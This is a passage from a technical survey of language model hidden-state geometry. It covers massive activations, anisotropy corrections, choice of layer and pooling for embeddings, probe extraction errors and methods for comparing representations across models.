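Some coordinates are far larger still, but only at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, such values occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The values appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Llama 2 13B has them only at the starting token. In Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

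The model needs these massive activations, but they hardly vary from text to text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and it could no longer predict text. Setting them to their averages over other texts had almost no effect. In later layers, most of the attention goes to the tokens with massive activations, and these activations seem to supply a constant that the attention blocks lack. Models that Sun and colleagues trained with separate learned constants in the attention blocks did not develop massive activations.

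This is consistent with the harmless removals in GPT-2 and XLNet, which took place in the final layer, where no attention block remains. Zeroing a value in layer 2, by contrast, affects 30 more layers. A model can also have both massive activations and coordinates that are large at many tokens. Llama 2 7B has ten such coordinates, and none of them is 1415 or 2533, where its massive activations occur.

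Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the abrupt jump in the massive coordinates to one coordinate in the input of a single feed-forward block. When that input coordinate passes a threshold, the block's output becomes approximately a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix, and those columns have very large entries in the massive coordinates.

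Massive activations also affect the full stops that Marks and Tegmark used to study truth. The full stop that closes a single statement is the first one in the text, so in Llama 2 7B its hidden state should contain massive values. Sun and colleagues suggest that models put these constant values at such tokens because punctuation carries little meaning. The values take up only two of the hidden state's 4,096 coordinates, so the others can still hold a summary of the sentence.

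*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma 3 exceeded the float16 maximum of about 65,500 and became infinities. A researcher who saves hidden states in float16 may therefore be unable to compute the cosine between them.

### What each correction repairs

The right correction depends on where the large coordinate comes from. The table extends the earlier example to three cases. In the last one, each text has ten tokens, and only the first token has the extra coordinate of 100. After mean pooling, each text's vector has an extra coordinate of 10 and a squared length of about 100 in the other coordinates.

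| Correction | 100 in every vector | 100 or −100 | 100 at the first of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 or −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Subtract the mean | 0 | 0.91 or −0.91 | 0 |
| Standardize | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the first token | 0.91 | 0.91 or −0.91 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean vector removes whatever all the texts share, including real content if the sample is uniform. In a sample of French texts, for instance, it removes most of what marks them as French. It also doesn't change the variance of any coordinate, and massive activations can have a high variance. Over 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the ordinary coordinates that Sun and colleagues examined had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. After subtracting the mean, that one coordinate still has about 20 times the combined variance of 4,000 coordinates with a standard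 deviation of 0.5.

Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so even a coordinate containing only faint noise counts as much as any other. Because standardizing treats each coordinate separately, it can fail to remove a dominant direction that is spread over many of them. The whitening used in the causal inner product would remove that direction.

Dropping the first token loses no information if it is a start token, since its hidden state is the same for every text. If the model has no start token, this removes the text's first word. It also doesn't correct for full stops or for coordinates that are large at every token.

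Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections against human ratings of word similarity. Standardizing worked best, improving results in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary greatly. When they also removed the seven main axes of variation, the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still scored poorly. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing.

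After correction, the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The apparent decline in word similarity performance in late layers therefore came from using cosine similarity. This can't explain why linear probes for sentiment also get worse in those layers, because probes don't use cosines.

All these corrections should be applied to a copy of the hidden states used only for analysis. Changing the values inside the running model can destroy its predictions, as happened in the experiment with Llama 2 7B.

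### Measurements across models

Anisotropy varies widely between newer models. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the last-token hidden states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The average cosine similarity between these states was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B but about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. The average within each model changed little from layer to layer. They left out the last layer because the final normalization alters it drastically.

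This sample contains no starting tokens and only one token per prompt. Earlier work on Llama found that the cosine similarity between embeddings rises over the layers, but it compared tokens from the same prompt. Schulte and Rügamer expect a rise in that case because the tokens draw on the same context. An average cosine similarity for Llama therefore means little unless we know which tokens were compared.

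Input tables also vary in how similar their rows are. In *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), the average cosine between rows ranges from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 to 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has an average cosine of only 0.05, although Shravan singles it out as the most anisotropic of the six models because its mean vector has a length of 21.99, about 60 times that of Llama 3.2 1B. If all rows have the same length ℓ and the mean vector is μ, the average cosine is ‖μ‖²/ℓ², which gives a row length of about 98 for GPT-OSS and about 1 for Llama. The long mean vector therefore mostly reflects long rows, and row length does not affect the cosine.

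The most extreme values come from Mamba, a type of language model that replaces attention with a recurrent state updated at every token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied a version with 130 million parameters. Its raw states after ten sentences on topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and the stock market had an average cosine of 0.9999, or an angle of less than one degree. Averaging the layer's outputs over the tokens of each sentence instead gave a cosine of only 0.45.

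| Model | Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Last tokens of different prompts | About 0.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Last tokens of different prompts | About 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Rows of the input table | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Rows of the input table | 0.45 |
| Mamba-130M | Raw states after ten unrelated sentences | 0.9999 |
| Mamba-130M | Mean-pooled outputs for the same sentences | 0.45 |

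The choice of texts also affects cosine similarity in Mamba. The mean-pooled outputs had an average cosine of 0.9966 on 1,500 sentence pairs from a semantic similarity test, compared with 0.45 on other texts. Paired sentences in these tests often resemble each other, which may explain part of the difference, but Wagh and Singh do not explain it.

### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

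*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that the transformer architecture tends to produce anisotropy. It reports the effect in character-level models, in transformers for other kinds of data and even in untrained layers. During training, the vectors that attention blocks compare with each other drift along a shared direction. This allows larger dot products, so attention can concentrate on a few tokens.

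Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, offer as counterexamples the large Pythia models, in which the learned final normalization makes the hidden states isotropic. Schulte and Rügamer's value of 0.8 for Pythia 6.9B is compatible with this result because they measured the layers before that normalization, whose weights can shrink a dominant coordinate. A model's hidden states can therefore be strongly anisotropic in the residual stream and become isotropic just before the output table.

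The counterexamples refute the claim that all transformer embeddings are anisotropic, but they do not show that the residual stream can avoid crowding entirely. Even Llama's cosine similarity of 0.2 is far higher than would be expected between random directions.

Anisotropy is not necessarily a defect. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier results showing that spreading embeddings perfectly evenly can prevent them from forming the clusters that linear classifiers need. Word frequency is one proposed cause of anisotropy. In the input tables of Pythia and SmolLM2, Bernas and colleagues found that the vectors of frequent tokens tended to move less during later training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was about −0.2 in one size and 0.1 in another,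 so frequency does not affect all models equally.

### Which linear findings survive

The constant term of a linear probe can cancel the effect of any component that all hidden states share. The maps of places and dates in Llama 2 therefore don't depend on whether unrelated names have a cosine similarity of 0 or 0.9. Standardizing the hidden states doesn't change which properties a linear probe can recover, but it does change how a penalty on large weights affects the probe.

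Sentence embeddings with a very high average cosine can still differ in ways a classifier can use. In tests by Wagh and Singh, mean-pooled RoBERTa embeddings had an average cosine of 0.98, yet a small non-linear probe classified the sentiment of 87.7% of sentences correctly. With raw Mamba states, the probe's accuracy was 79.0%. On a test of grammatical acceptability, however, the probe for those states gave every sentence the same label. Wagh and Singh attribute this to an almost constant input, but the sentiment result shows that the states contained usable information, in differences that begin around the fourth decimal place. Standardizing the states first might have made that information easier to use.

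*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard training, decoder transformers almost surely map different prompts to different hidden states. The paper also reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. So even when the hidden states of two different texts have a cosine near 1, they almost surely still differ, although the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can detect the difference.

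A constant shared by all the embeddings doesn't affect the difference between two group means, because subtraction cancels it. A coordinate that varies strongly across texts is a bigger problem. If its standard deviation is 141 and each group has 100 texts, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 20 in that coordinate, which could outweigh the real differences in all the others. Steering tests would reveal this failure.

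Findings based on the cosine between hidden states are much less reliable. Raw average cosines can't show that one layer is more contextual than another, or that one model distinguishes texts better. Nearest neighbours may share a position or a punctuation mark instead of a meaning. Angles between probe directions also change when a researcher standardizes the hidden states before fitting the probes. Even the finding that middle layers compress their texts needs to be checked for massive activations, because one coordinate with most of the variance makes any set of vectors look compressed.

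Cosine similarity may not measure meaning even after correction. Shravan subtracted the mean from the six input tables and then looked up the nearest neighbours of various words. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, and did not include "running" or "runner".

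## Whole texts: which layer and which tokens to use

Search engines and clustering tools compare embeddings of whole texts, usually taken from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice by scoring the embeddings from every layer of several models.

### Middle layers on a text-embedding benchmark

Skean and colleagues used 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the state-space model Mamba, the encoder BERT, and LLM2Vec, a group of decoders that other researchers had modified so that every token can attend to every other.

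| Kind of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | Finding the intent of a bank customer's question |
| Sentence similarity | 9 | Rating how close two sentences are in meaning |
| Clustering | 6 | Grouping Reddit posts by subject |
| Reranking | 4 | Ranking possible duplicates of a technical question |
| Pair classification | 3 | Deciding whether two questions are duplicates |

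In nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. Luck can't explain a gap of 16 points averaged over many tasks, although at least one of the 23 earlier layers in a 24-layer model would usually beat the last by luck alone.

Skean and colleagues don't name the pooling rule in their description of the benchmark setup. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) used mean pooling in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* and found the same pattern. The table gives their scores for the last layer, followed by those for the best layer.

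| Classification task | Pythia 410M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions by intent | 61.2 / 66.7 | 62.2 / 72.3 | 68.3 / 71.9 | 48.1 / 71.0 |
| Messages by emotion | 33.5 / 35.0 | 26.9 / 31.3 | 34.2 / 38.4 | 30.2 / 36.4 |
| Assistant requests by domain | 80.9 / 83.8 | 80.8 / 87.1 | 84.4 / 89.0 | 71.8 / 87.9 |
| Assistant requests by intent | 67.0 / 71.2 | 68.0 / 75.4 | 73.4 / 78.2 | 56.7 / 76.9 |
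| Poems by sentiment | 42.4 / 45.7 | 35.7 / 42.8 | 41.0 / 47.0 | 37.3 / 45.7 |

The average gain is 3.5 points for Pythia and 14.8 for Qwen3. Part of Qwen3's gain may come from the final normalization. The model has 36 layers, but Ulanovski and colleagues count 37, so they probably used the list of hidden states that starts with the input embedding and ends with the normalized vector.

The best layer also depends on the task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) reports that useful information does not increase steadily with depth. Its method therefore selects several layers for each task, judging each candidate by what it adds to the layers already selected. Ulanovski and colleagues found that a learned weighted sum of all the layers often scored below the last layer alone. A small neural network that lets the layers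 exchange information beat the best single layer by 25 points on average.

### Compression as an explanation

Skean and colleagues propose that middle layers strike a balance. They discard noise but keep the information that tasks need, whereas the last layer can become too specialized in predicting tokens. To measure compression, they take the hidden states of all tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ, and calculate the entropy

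S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ.

If a text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1 and S is log 2. If both tokens have the vector (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and S is 0. The exponential of S is roughly the number of different directions among the token vectors, which is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

They call this prompt entropy. Dataset entropy applies the same formula to the mean-pooled vectors of many texts. Effective rank is a related count of the directions the vectors spread across. Curvature is the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next. Three other measures, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, test whether two copies of a text with different random typos still have similar vectors.

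In Pythia, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop was deeper in larger models and later in training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that BERT needs less compression because its attention covers all the tokens at once. They describe Mamba's curves as flatter than Pythia's, although they write in one figure caption that both models show pronounced changes.

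They attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. Results from image models support this explanation. In four vision transformers trained without autoregression, accuracy rose up to the last layer. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had both the entropy dip and the best accuracy in its middle layers.

But the language models fit this explanation less well. Mamba is also autoregressive, so a flat curve for it would mean that autoregressive training alone doesn't produce a dip. BERT's middle layers beat its last layer without strong compression, so the advantage must have another cause in at least that model. LiDAR, one of the typo measures, should be high where typos barely change a text's vector, but in Pythia it was lowest in the middle layers.

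Massive activations may partly cause the dip. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are at right angles to each other and each have a squared length of 100. The entropy then corresponds to 100 directions. If one token's squared length rises to 1,000,000, that token accounts for 99% of the total squared length and the entropy corresponds to only 1.1 directions, although the other 99 tokens have not changed.

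Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at each step within a layer. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks showed only mild compression, and the sharp drop in entropy appeared after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. They interpret this as noise filtering. Massive activations would produce the same pattern, since they remain in the residual stream for many layers and most blocks add nothing of similar size. Repeating the measurement without the first token would help separate the two explanations.

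### Scientific topics in 11 decoder models

The last layers did best in a study by Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. The researchers gave 11 decoders, from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters), up to 20,000 abstracts of scientific papers on each of six topics: computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology and statistics.

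At every layer, they took the hidden state of the last input token and fitted a support vector machine to each of the 15 pairs of topics. This classifier uses the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups, and they set it to tolerate almost no errors. Average accuracy rose towards the final layers, where most pairs were perfectly separable. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering.

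With twice as many points as dimensions, a flat boundary can separate randomly labelled points about half the time, and with many more points it almost never can. Chance therefore can't explain why a flat boundary separates 40,000 abstracts in the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B. Chance could matter more for a small topic in Mistral Small 3, which has 5,120 coordinates. Saglam and colleagues excluded economics and quantitative finance because they had fewer than 4,000 abstracts.

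The separation doesn't depend only on technical terms. Saglam and colleagues masked rare words first and then increasingly common ones. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50–60%.

In Gemma and Mistral, accuracy went up and down between neighbouring layers rather than rising smoothly. Gemma alternates between layers that attend to all earlier tokens and layers that attend only to nearby ones, and separability was lower after the local layers. For Mistral, Saglam and colleagues suggest the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. This explanation is less convincing because Mistral uses grouped-query attention in every layer, and Llama 3.1 also uses it without showing the same pattern.

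Saglam and colleagues found compression in all 11 models, but how it changed with depth varied by architecture, often without the dip in the middle layers that others had reported.

### Task, pooling or measure

Differences between the tasks could explain why middle layers did best in one study and the last layers in the other. A paper's topic affects which words are likely until the end of the abstract, so information about it is still useful in the last layers. The emotion of a short message may matter less for predicting the next word. But MTEB also includes topic tasks, and on one of them, sorting assistant requests by domain, Qwen3 8B's last layer scored 16 points below its best layer.

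Pooling alone is an unlikely explanation. If the last layers drop information that isn't needed to predict the next token, this should harm last-token pooling at least as much as mean pooling, yet Saglam and colleagues used last-token pooling and saw no decline. However, none of these studies compares both pooling rules at every layer on the same texts, so the effect of pooling is untested.

The choice of measure is the best-supported explanation. In 22 of the 32 MTEB tasks, the score depends on distances or similarities between embeddings, which a few large coordinates can distort. Such coordinates don't affect linear separability. In the word similarity tests, too, the apparent decline in the last layers disappeared after correcting for them.

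For the ten classification tasks, Ulanovski and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the last layer's embeddings. It beat the best single layer's benchmark score in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the bank questions, it raised Qwen3 8B's last-layer score from 48.1 to 81.4, compared with 71.0 for the best layer. The last layer therefore still contains the information, though in a form that the simpler evaluation uses poorly. Because the network is non-linear, its success doesn't show that a linear probe would do as well.

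In the topic study, once most pairs of topics are perfectly separable, the gap between them could shrink in the next layer without lowering accuracy. Separating the texts used to fit a boundary is also easier than classifying new ones.

For similarity search without training, a middle layer is the safer choice unless the embeddings have been corrected for dominant coordinates. With thousands of labelled texts, the last layers may work just as well, and comparing layers on validation data can show which to use.

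### Averaging over generated tokens

A decoder can also continue the text, which produces a second set of hidden states. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted Qwen3 14B to imagine what it would look like to see the scene in a caption. They saved the last-layer hidden states of the first 128 tokens of its answer. They used centered kernel alignment to test whether captions with similar embeddings belonged to images that also had similar embeddings in DINOv2, a separate vision model.

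The average over all generated tokens matched the vision model better than any single token. With mean pooling, the score was 0.410 for the generated tokens and 0.184 for the prompt tokens, even though the prompt already contained the whole caption. The scores rose as the model moved from a generic introduction to relevant facts and a description of the scene. Mean-pooled generated tokens also did better in retrieval, ranking and clustering.

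Averaging the prompt tokens did no better than using the best tokens near the end of the prompt. Early prompt tokens dilute the average because they can't attend to the rest of the caption, whereas every generated token can attend to all of it.

Wang and colleagues also averaged the first, middle and last thirds of each answer separately and combined the three vectors in different proportions. Mixtures scored higher than any single third, and the same was true for mathematics problems, science questions and proteins. They conclude that the parts of an answer carry complementary information.

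There is a simpler possibility. Suppose each hidden state is

hₜ = c + eₜ,

where c is the content of the caption and eₜ is unrelated variation from the particular token. Averaging 128 tokens with independent variation leaves c unchanged and makes the typical size of the rest about 11 times smaller. Mixtures would then beat single parts even if every part contained exactly the same information.

Wang and colleagues treat averaging as a possible confounder, because it can affect alignment scores even when the captions and images are shuffled. The retrieval and clustering results make it unlikely that the whole improvement is an artefact of the score. Generating 128 tokens for every text takes much more compute than processing the prompt once.

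### Last, mean and max pooling on company reports

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) compared all three pooling rules on sentences from company reports and news articles, and found that none was best every time. For each of three subjects, they had 2,000 sentences that experts had labelled as relevant or not. They fitted a linear probe at nearly every layer of four models and combined the probes' scores into one prediction.

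| Subject | Best pooling | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Last token | Qwen3 8B | 0.951 |
| Social | Max | Qwen3 8B | 0.922 |
| Governance | Max | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.864 |

These wins are weak evidence that one pooling rule is better than another. On governance, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.860, give or take about 0.016, with the pooling rule that had done best on the validation data. That is only 0.004 below its score with max pooling.

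The wording around the sentence mattered more. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence in a template that usually defined the subject and ended with words such as "Answer:". Across seven versions of the template, the accuracy of last-token probes on governance varied by 3 to 5 percentage points. The accuracy of probes with max pooling varied by only 1.4 points in Qwen3 8B.

Mean pooling was clearly better at estimating how much of a text concerns a subject. Hazenoot and colleagues built paragraphs of ten sentences, of which k were relevant. The rank correlation between k and the probe's score was 0.82 to 0.93 with mean pooling, depending on the model and subject, and 0.61 to 0.89 with the pooling rule that had done best at classifying single sentences.

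Suppose relevant sentences score 1 on a probe, other sentences score 0, and all are equally long. Because the mean is linear, a ten-sentence paragraph with k relevant sentences has a mean-pooled score of k/10. If a single coordinate marks relevance, max pooling gives the same value for one relevant sentence as for ten.

### Reading a fixed token by mistake

Choosing the last token of a chat model's prompt can be a mistake because that token may not belong to the text. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake themselves. They wanted a probe to distinguish short-term from long-term choices in Qwen3 4B. One question asked what an organization should focus on, and the answers were "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development".

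They joined each question to one of its answers and applied the model's chat template. The template adds a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break, so the last position was the same line break in every prompt. To correct the error, they read the last token of the answer, which comes just before the marker that closes the user's turn.

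| | Final line break | Last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |
| Accuracy of the best probe | About 93% | 99.2% |

They define the steering vector in their glossary as the mean difference between long-term and short-term choices, but say elsewhere that they took its direction from the probe. If it is the mean difference, the two groups were almost 12 times farther apart at the corrected position. But the correction raised the probe's accuracy by only about 6 points, or about seven of the roughly 120 test texts.

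Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the earlier vector as essentially noise, but a probe on pure noise would be right about half the time. Attention can carry information from the answer to the line break, as it does to the full stop after a true or false statement.

A probe can also use a short difference if the hidden states vary little around it. Suppose that both groups follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along the mean difference, and that Δ is the distance between their means. The accuracy of a threshold halfway between them is

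Φ(Δ / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An accuracy of 93% with Δ = 2.62 requires σ to be about 0.9, and 99.2% with Δ = 30.30 requires about 6.3. In this simplified model, the signal is 12 times larger at the last token of the answer, but the variation is 7 times larger too. More variation is plausible there because each answer can end in a different word. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also standardized every coordinate before fitting the probe, so the absolute size of the hidden states hardly mattered.

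The last word can also help the probe directly. At the corrected position, accuracy was already about 80% in the first layer, which suggests that individual words reveal much of the answer. But the best probe also exceeded 95% on a second set of questions with different vocabulary, so it had learned more than a list of words.

The tokens of the chat template are sometimes useful. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the model to choose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. In layer 31, the hidden states for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the marker that closes the user's turn but had clearly separated by the time the model reached the word "assistant". The template tokens are therefore better for predicting what the model will choose, while the last token of the answer is better for classifying the answer itself.

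The best layer for reading a text may differ from the best layer for steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the most accurate probe was in layer 26, but adding the steering vector worked best in layers 19 to 22. Without steering, the average difference in log-probability between long-term and short-term answers was 0.17. Steering at the same strength raised it to between 0.68 and 0.72 in layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 in layer 26.

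Probe accuracy alone would not have exposed the extraction error, since 93% looks like a success. The input embeddings provide a simple check. If the extraction point is a fixed token, its input embedding is the same for every text, so the mean difference there is exactly zero and no probe can do better than chance.

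## Comparing the geometry of different models

A direction for empathy or truth is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of a hidden state, and these numbers depend on the model's axes. Take a model with 4,096 coordinates, group them into pairs and rotate each pair by 90°, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). To keep the model's behaviour the same, rotate both vocabulary tables and the output of every block in this way, and have each block rotate its input back before using it. Normalization causes no trouble, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length and the learned weights can move into the next matrix. The dot product of each output row with the final hidden state is the same as before, and so are the predictions. Yet every direction is now at right angles to its old counterpart:

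(a, b)·(−b, a) = −ab + ab = 0.

A cosine of zero between two models' truth directions is therefore no evidence that the models represent truth differently. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

### Three empathy probes

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for an empathy direction in Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. Two larger models wrote 50 pairs of responses to situations in which someone's distress conflicts with a task. In each pair, one response put the person first and the other the task. Cadile used the mean difference between the two kinds of response in 35 pairs as the direction and tested it on the other 15. At the best layer, the AUROC (the probability that a random empathic text scores higher than a random unempathic one) was 1.00 for Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 for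 Dolphin.

The probes agreed much less on 12 new texts by Phi-3. Cadile reports that the Phi-3 probe's scores had a correlation of −0.06 with the Qwen probe's and 0.18 with the Dolphin probe's, and attributes this to the models' different coordinates. But each score is a dot product within one model, so rotating Qwen's hidden states together with its probe would leave all 12 scores unchanged. Rotation alone therefore can't explain the disagreement.

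Twelve texts are also too few to establish that the probes disagree. In such a small sample, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.7. If the probes do disagree, they may have learned different features. Random directions in Phi-3 had an average AUROC of 0.50 on the original test texts, with a standard deviation of 0.24, more than twice what one would expect if the two groups of texts did not differ. The groups therefore probably differ along many directions, and each probe could separate them by a different mixture of tone, vocabulary and empathy.

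### Distances between tokens

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compare models using the cosine similarities between token embeddings rather than their coordinates. They drew 20,000 tokens at random, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, and correlated the roughly 200 million values from one model with those from another. Rotating a model's embeddings doesn't change these values, and the number of values doesn't depend on the model's width, so models of different widths can be compared.

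The method needs the same tokens in both models, so the comparison covered only models that share a tokenizer: four sizes of GPT-2, five Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma 2. Most correlations within a family were high, and those between a Llama 3 model and its instruction-tuned version were close to 1. The exceptions were the Gemma 2 models, whose embedding tables correlated poorly with one another, and the larger Llama 3 models, which have untied input and output tables and correlated well with the rest of the family only in their output tables.

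The second exception fits the earlier finding that tied tables resemble output tables more than input tables. Untied input tables may also differ from one another because their vectors stay closer to their random starting values.

The agreement among the Llama 3 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model, and the 11B vision model by adding image layers to it. The GPT-2 models are a better test because OpenAI trained each size separately, though on the same collection of text.

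Lee, Weber and colleagues also compared how each token relates to its neighbours. They approximated its vector eᵢ by a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, choosing the weights that minimize

‖eᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼeⱼ‖², with Σ wᵢⱼ = 1.

A token halfway between two neighbours would get a weight of 0.5 for each. For most tokens, the weights were very similar across models, even in Gemma 2. Some tokens had a similarity of zero, perhaps because they almost never occur in the training text and their vectors are still random.

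Another test measured how many axes of variation are needed to account for 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, the count was 577 for "police", whose neighbours include "cops" and "Officers", and 633 for the fragment "ussed", whose neighbours have little in common. For random vectors, it was about 605. The counts correlated well between models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but not in Gemma 2.

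### What equal predictions guarantee

As the theory of word pairs showed, training does not determine these angles, because an invertible linear map can change them without affecting any prediction. Roeder and colleagues proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that, under certain conditions, if two models from a large family make the same predictions, their representations differ only by a linear map.

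For next-token prediction, the argument starts from the log-odds. Let z(x) be one model's final hidden state for the text x and u(y) its output row for token y, and let z′ and u′ be the same for another model. If both models give the same probabilities, then for any token y and a fixed token y₀,

z(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)) = z′(x)·(u′(y) − u′(y₀)).

Suppose both models have d coordinates. Choose d tokens whose differences u(y) − u(y₀) point in independent directions, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix D. With D′ for the same tokens in the other model, the equations become Dz(x) = D′z′(x), so

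z(x) = D⁻¹D′z′(x).

The matrix D⁻¹D′ is the same for every text, so one linear map converts all of the second model's final hidden states into the first model's.

The proof fails if there are no such d tokens. For example, a model might have two coordinates and the output rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The hidden states (2, 3) and (2, −50) then give the same predictions, because no row uses the second coordinate. Another model could store anything in that coordinate, including a non-linear function of the first. Marconato and colleagues drop the requirement in *All or None* (2024), and a linear map can then connect only the parts of the hidden states that affect the predictions. The requirement is plausible for large language models, since they have many more tokens than coordinates.

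The assumption of equal predictions is less realistic. Two models with widths of 2,048 and 4,096 can't have exactly equal predictions if both use all their dimensions, because the log-odds of the narrower one vary in at most 2,048 directions. Nearly equal predictions guarantee much less than exactly equal ones. For example, if a direction affects only a token whose probability is always around one in a million, two models can represent that direction in unrelated ways with almost no difference in loss. However, in experiments with limited data, Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to a linear match as models and datasets grew.

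The theorem also covers only the vector just before the output table, so two models could make the same predictions even if no linear map connects their middle layers.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the shared cosines in GPT-2 and Llama 3, since a linear map can change angles. Similar training procedures probably lead to similar solutions among the many with equal loss. The low agreement in Gemma 2 could reflect a linear distortion between its tables or a difference that is more than a linear distortion. Repeating the comparison with the causal inner product, which linear distortions don't affect, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

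### What each measure ignores

Comparisons of hidden states mostly use two scores. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), the researcher runs the same n texts through both models, subtracts the average hidden state from each set, and stores the results as the rows of X and Y. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the dot products between texts in one model are proportional to those in the other. Nearest-neighbour agreement is the share of a text's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all texts.

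Nearest-neighbour agreement and CKA can differ widely. Suppose one model places three pairs of texts on a line, at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 20 and 21, and another model swaps the positions of the first two pairs. Every text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the agreement for k = 1 is perfect, but CKA is only 0.25.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts measures for comparing the geometry of two models by which changes of coordinates leave them unaffected. The table does this for coordinate changes in only one of the two models. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of coordinates in each model that correlate most strongly with each other.

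| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions from two models | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Distance between two texts in one model | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Distance left after a Procrustes map | Same | Changes | Changes |
| CKA | Same | Same | Changes |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | Same | Same | Changes |
| Whether differences are parallel | Same | Same | Same |
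| CCA | Same | Same | Same |

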